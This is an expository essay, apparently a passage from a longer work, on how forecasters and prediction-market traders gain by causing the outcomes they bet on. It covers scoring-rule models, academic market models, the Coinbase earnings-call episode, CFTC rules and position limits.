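She is therefore paid for surprising her friend. If she doesn't care whether she exercises and her friend forecasts a 0.7 chance that she will, she earns 0.49 by reporting 0 and staying home. The competition makes interference more tempting, because under the Brier score alone she would have gained only 0.21 by making the outcome certain rather than leaving a 0.7 chance of going.

The scheme works better if changing her conduct is costly. Under the Brier score alone, the earlier agent with p₀ = 0.6 and k = 3 raises her probability of going to 0.8. If her friend forecasts 0.6, moving to 0.8 earns her 0.04 and costs her 0.06, so she stays at 0.6 and reports it. Once both have reported 0.6, she earns the same whether or not she goes. The ordinary Brier score affects her conduct as if she were competing against someone who always forecasts 0.5. A well-informed friend instead forecasts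 her original probability of going, which is 0.6 here.

This requires k to be above 2 and the friend to know p₀. If the friend forecasts 0.5, the agent moves to 0.8 as before. A principal who can find such a well-informed friend could pay only the friend.

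## What goes wrong in prediction markets when traders can decide the outcome?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The usual yes-or-no contract pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.20 suggests a chance of about 20%. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) bases its model on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where a trader can buy a "yes" and a "no" together for 1 and sell whichever one she doesn't want. The two prices therefore add up to 1, and every "yes" has a matching "no".

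Suppose a trader buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 0.20. She gains 800 if the event happens and loses 200 if it doesn't. Once she holds the contracts, the event is worth 1,000 to her, whatever she paid for them. If it wouldn't happen without her, she gains by making it happen for less than 1,000. If she plans this before buying, making it happen has to cost less than 800 for her to profit, because she also has to pay 200 for the contracts.

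A scoring rule gives a forecaster a similar stake in the event, but the principal limits its size. Under the mayor's rule, the gym-goer never had more than 100 at stake on her visit. In a market, the trader chooses the size of her own position, within the limits of her money and how many people will bet against her. Those people pay her winnings, so she may collect far more than any principal would pay for a forecast.

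However, buying a large position tends to raise the price. If the price climbs steadily from 0.20 to 0.60 as she buys, the 1,000 contracts cost her 400, and she gains 600 instead of 800. Other traders may also guess why someone is buying so much. If they all knew that she could cause the event and meant to, nobody would sell her a "yes" contract for less than 1, and she would gain nothing. She therefore has to hide her plan, whereas an agent who predicts her own actions for a principal announces it.

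Every contract has two sides, so someone always gains if the event doesn't happen. A company can avoid this by paying extra to give every trader a stake in success, and Shi and colleagues calculated the extra cost.

### Colleagues who bet against each other

Ottaviani and Sørensen model a company's internal market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders are employees who start with different opinions, receive private information and dislike risk. Each can also make success more or less likely, at a cost to herself. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders take the price as given. They admit this may be unrealistic, but it lets them study manipulation of the outcome separately from manipulation of the price.

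Employees who bet on success work for it, and those who bet on failure work against it. In the model, a trader increases her effort until the cost of a little more equals

(her probability of success − the price) / her aversion to risk,

where a negative value means that she works against the project.

Suppose an optimist gives the project a 0.5 chance of success and a pessimist gives it 0.1, after allowing for what both will do. If they are equally averse to risk, the price is 0.25. The optimist's estimate is 0.25 above the price, and the pessimist's is 0.15 below it. If the cost of further effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, the pessimist works 60% as hard against the project as the optimist works for it, and three-quarters of their combined effort cancels out.

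The remaining quarter makes success more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that two equally risk-averse traders on balance raise the chance of success if the price is below 0.5 and lower it if the price is above 0.5. Their positions are the same size, but a given effort changes a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1, so the trader whose belief is closer to 0.5 tries harder. The market therefore moves the project's chance of success towards 0.5, whereas the Brier score gives a single agent an incentive to move the probability away from 0.5.

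The price in this model correctly reflects everyone's interference, but only because the model assumes a particular attitude to risk. Under other attitudes, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be somewhat biased. They leave for later work the question of how much employees interfere in practice.

### Two traders who settle the outcome themselves

Interference can also make the price almost uninformative. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study a market whose contract pays the average of its traders' own votes. The model fits an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings students gave their instructors.

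Alice and Bob each form a private opinion of the instructor, good or bad. Alice trades first and Bob second, and then both vote 1 or 0. Each is paid the score of the price after their trade minus the score of the price before it. There is no penalty for voting dishonestly. Bob might not get to trade, in which case he votes honestly.

Suppose the market uses the squared-error score and the price starts at 0.5. Alice lowers it to 0.25. She now gains from a low average, so Bob knows that she will vote 0. He has two options:

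- He can vote 0 as well. The average is then 0, and he earns 0.25² = 0.0625 by moving the price to 0.
- He can vote 1. The average is then 0.5, and he earns the same 0.0625 by moving the price back to 0.5.

Alice stops lowering the price at 0.25, because Bob would earn more by voting against her if she went any further. In equilibrium, he votes the same way she does. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625, and whoever runs the market pays both amounts. They need no secret agreement, because Bob can work out her vote from the price.

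The final price of 0 matches the outcome, but neither vote necessarily reflects what the voter thinks of the teaching. Bob ignores his own opinion, and Alice's move shows only which way she expected an honest Bob to vote.

If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice does better to move the price to the average vote she expects, and other people can then usually infer her opinion. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the instructor, she reveals her expectation only when the chance that he won't trade is above 95%. In two examples with the logarithmic score, the thresholds are 83% and 96%.

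This severe result applies when two people control the whole outcome. Chakraborty and Das expect traders to have little incentive to manipulate when each has only a small effect on the outcome. When people who don't trade also vote, the price can reveal some private information even if Alice's trade does not.

### When the work itself is paid

Voting carries no penalty in that model, but employees usually have their own reasons to work hard or slack off. In Di and colleagues' model, two employees decide each week whether to put high effort into a shared project, then trade on whether it will succeed. High effort brings each of them either a net reward or a net loss.

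If the reward is large enough, both employees work hard and the price goes to 1. If the work takes enough effort, both slack off and the price goes to 0, although the proof of this also requires one employee to have less than a third of the influence. Either way, they report truthfully and act as they would have without the market, so it doesn't harm the project, but it also doesn't get them to work on a project they would otherwise neglect.

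With two equally influential employees working over two weeks, the reward for a week's high effort must exceed 1/8 to deter slacking off, on a scale where the best and worst possible scores differ by 2. Suppose the price is 1 because everyone expects hard work. An employee who slacks off for one week lowers the chance of success to 0.75, and she gains 2 × 0.25² = 1/8 by betting accordingly.

Without any reward or cost, the market price is misleading. In one example, the price starts at 0.75, and one employee slacks off in both weeks while the other works hard in both. The project has a 0.5 chance of success, but the final price is 0.81.

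But the threshold of 1/8 is probably too low. In the model's equations, an employee choosing her effort in the second week considers that week's trade but ignores her open bet from the first week. Suppose the price starts at 1 and she bets in the first week that the chance is only 0.5. If she then slacks off in both weeks, she gains 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and loses two weekly rewards, so each reward must be more than 0.25 to prevent this.

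Di and colleagues also assume that traders are indifferent to risk, and their simulations of projects longer than four weeks were inconclusive. Even so, the job should clearly pay more than the bet. A company that runs its own market can ensure this by keeping bets small, but it can't limit bets on a public exchange, where an engineer may be able to buy 10,000 contracts on her own product's launch.

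### The Coinbase earnings call

In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." People had been betting on whether speakers would say these words during the call. Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported $84,000 in bets. According to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*, more than $80,000 of this was on the exchange Kalshi and roughly $4,000 on its competitor Polymarket.

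Armstrong said on the call that he had been following the bets, and later wrote that reading out the words was fun and spontaneous. Fortune (2025) chose a post mocking the episode as its meme of the week, with the caption "Is market manipulation funny?"

He plainly decided the outcome with the market in mind, but there is no public evidence that he traded on it. Traders who held "no" contracts on those words lost just as much as they would have if he had been betting against them. But a speaker who can bet has a reason to rig the call every quarter, while a joke on one call gives nobody a continuing reason to do so.

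Contracts on what someone will say are unusually easy to rig. A football player who wants to lose has to play badly in front of a crowd, and an engineer who delays a launch may risk her job. Armstrong needed only a few seconds at the end of a call, so even a position of a few dozen contracts would have made it worthwhile to say the words.

### Rules for traders and rules for contracts

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, claims the power to punish insider trading on prediction markets under Rule 180.1, a 2011 rule modelled on a securities rule. De Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, argues that this rule is not enough. By March 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff had also issued an advisory on illegal trading practices in these markets (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026, *The CFTC, Prediction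 Markets and Event Contracts*).

Insider-trading rules mainly target people who misuse information they had a duty to protect or disclose. That fits an employee who bets on her company's secret launch date, but it fits less well when someone bets on her own plans, because she hasn't taken the information from anyone. Buying contracts and then secretly rigging the result might still count as fraud or manipulation.

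The CFTC's authority also depends on whether these contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract that it regulates, and courts have disagreed about this. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed to settle the question by naming event contracts in its definition of a swap, according to Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026). Several states say that the exchanges are running illegal gambling businesses.

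In November the CFTC adopted new reporting rules for many event contracts, with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. This information could help investigators tell whether a speaker was joking or had placed a bet. But the first requirements don't apply until 60 days after official publication, and others apply no earlier than July 2027, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

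Regulators can also restrict which contracts are traded. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule for deciding when contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war or gaming are against the public interest. According to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026), "gaming" means the game, such as a sports match, not the bet on it. The rule takes effect after 60 days. In the same week the CFTC proposed a further rule against fraud and dishonest markets.

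Restricting which contracts an exchange offers makes sense when almost anyone could cause the event. An exchange can't identify everyone capable of an assassination and bar them from trading, but if it doesn't offer the contract, nobody can profit from the killing through that market. With an earnings call, the exchange knows who will speak and can bar those people, though they could still trade through friends.

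An exchange can also limit how many contracts each trader holds. If the limit is 500, a trader can gain at most 500 by changing the outcome, which is too little to justify an action that costs 1,000. Huang and Shoham proposed such limits in 2014. Di and colleagues point out that limits may also stop traders from revealing everything they know.

### Do these trades make prices more accurate?

Some economists see a benefit in letting insiders trade, because the price then reflects what they know. Hanson (2007) argues in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that limits on insider trading may encourage investment but may also discourage companies from experimenting with prediction markets.

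This argument is stronger for people who know the outcome than for people who choose it. Suppose the price starts at the event's true probability. The table shows each kind of trader's average gain per contract if she can trade at that price and either outcome costs her nothing to bring about.

| Price of "yes" | Trader who knows the outcome | Trader who chooses the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
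| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.20, a trader who knows the outcome but can't change it can buy "yes" for a profit of 0.80 one time in five, and "no" for a profit of 0.20 the rest of the time. A trader who controls the event can earn 0.80 every time by making the unlikely outcome happen, so she earns the most by surprising everyone else, like the gym-goer who competed against her friend's forecast.

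If the trader whose purchases raised the price from 0.20 to 0.60 merely knew that the event would happen, she improved the price, reducing its squared error from 0.64 to 0.16. But if the event had a 0.2 chance until she decided to cause it, the original price had an average squared error of 0.16, and the error is still 0.16 after her trading. Her decision raised the error to 0.64, and her trades corrected only part of that error. Anyone who relied on the earlier price has planned for the wrong outcome.

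A prediction market can't always exclude people who can influence the outcome without also excluding people who know about it. As Chakraborty and Das note, a congressional staff member may know how a vote will go partly because she can influence it. Banning her from trading protects the vote, but the market loses her information.

Other traders will also protect themselves, which makes the market less informative. Suppose an event has a 0.2 chance, and a trader thinks that one time in ten the person on the other side can dictate the result. She should sell "yes" only for 0.28 or more, because the buyer might make the event happen, and buy "yes" only for 0.18 or less, because the seller might prevent it. Someone who can't control the result but has evidence that the chance is 0.25 then has no reason to trade with her, so the price doesn't reflect that evidence.

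The harm from interference also depends on the event. Saying a particular word on an earnings call to rig a market does little damage beyond the lost bets, but few people need an accurate forecast of that word. An accurate forecast of a launch date is much more useful, but deliberately delaying the launch also does much more harm.
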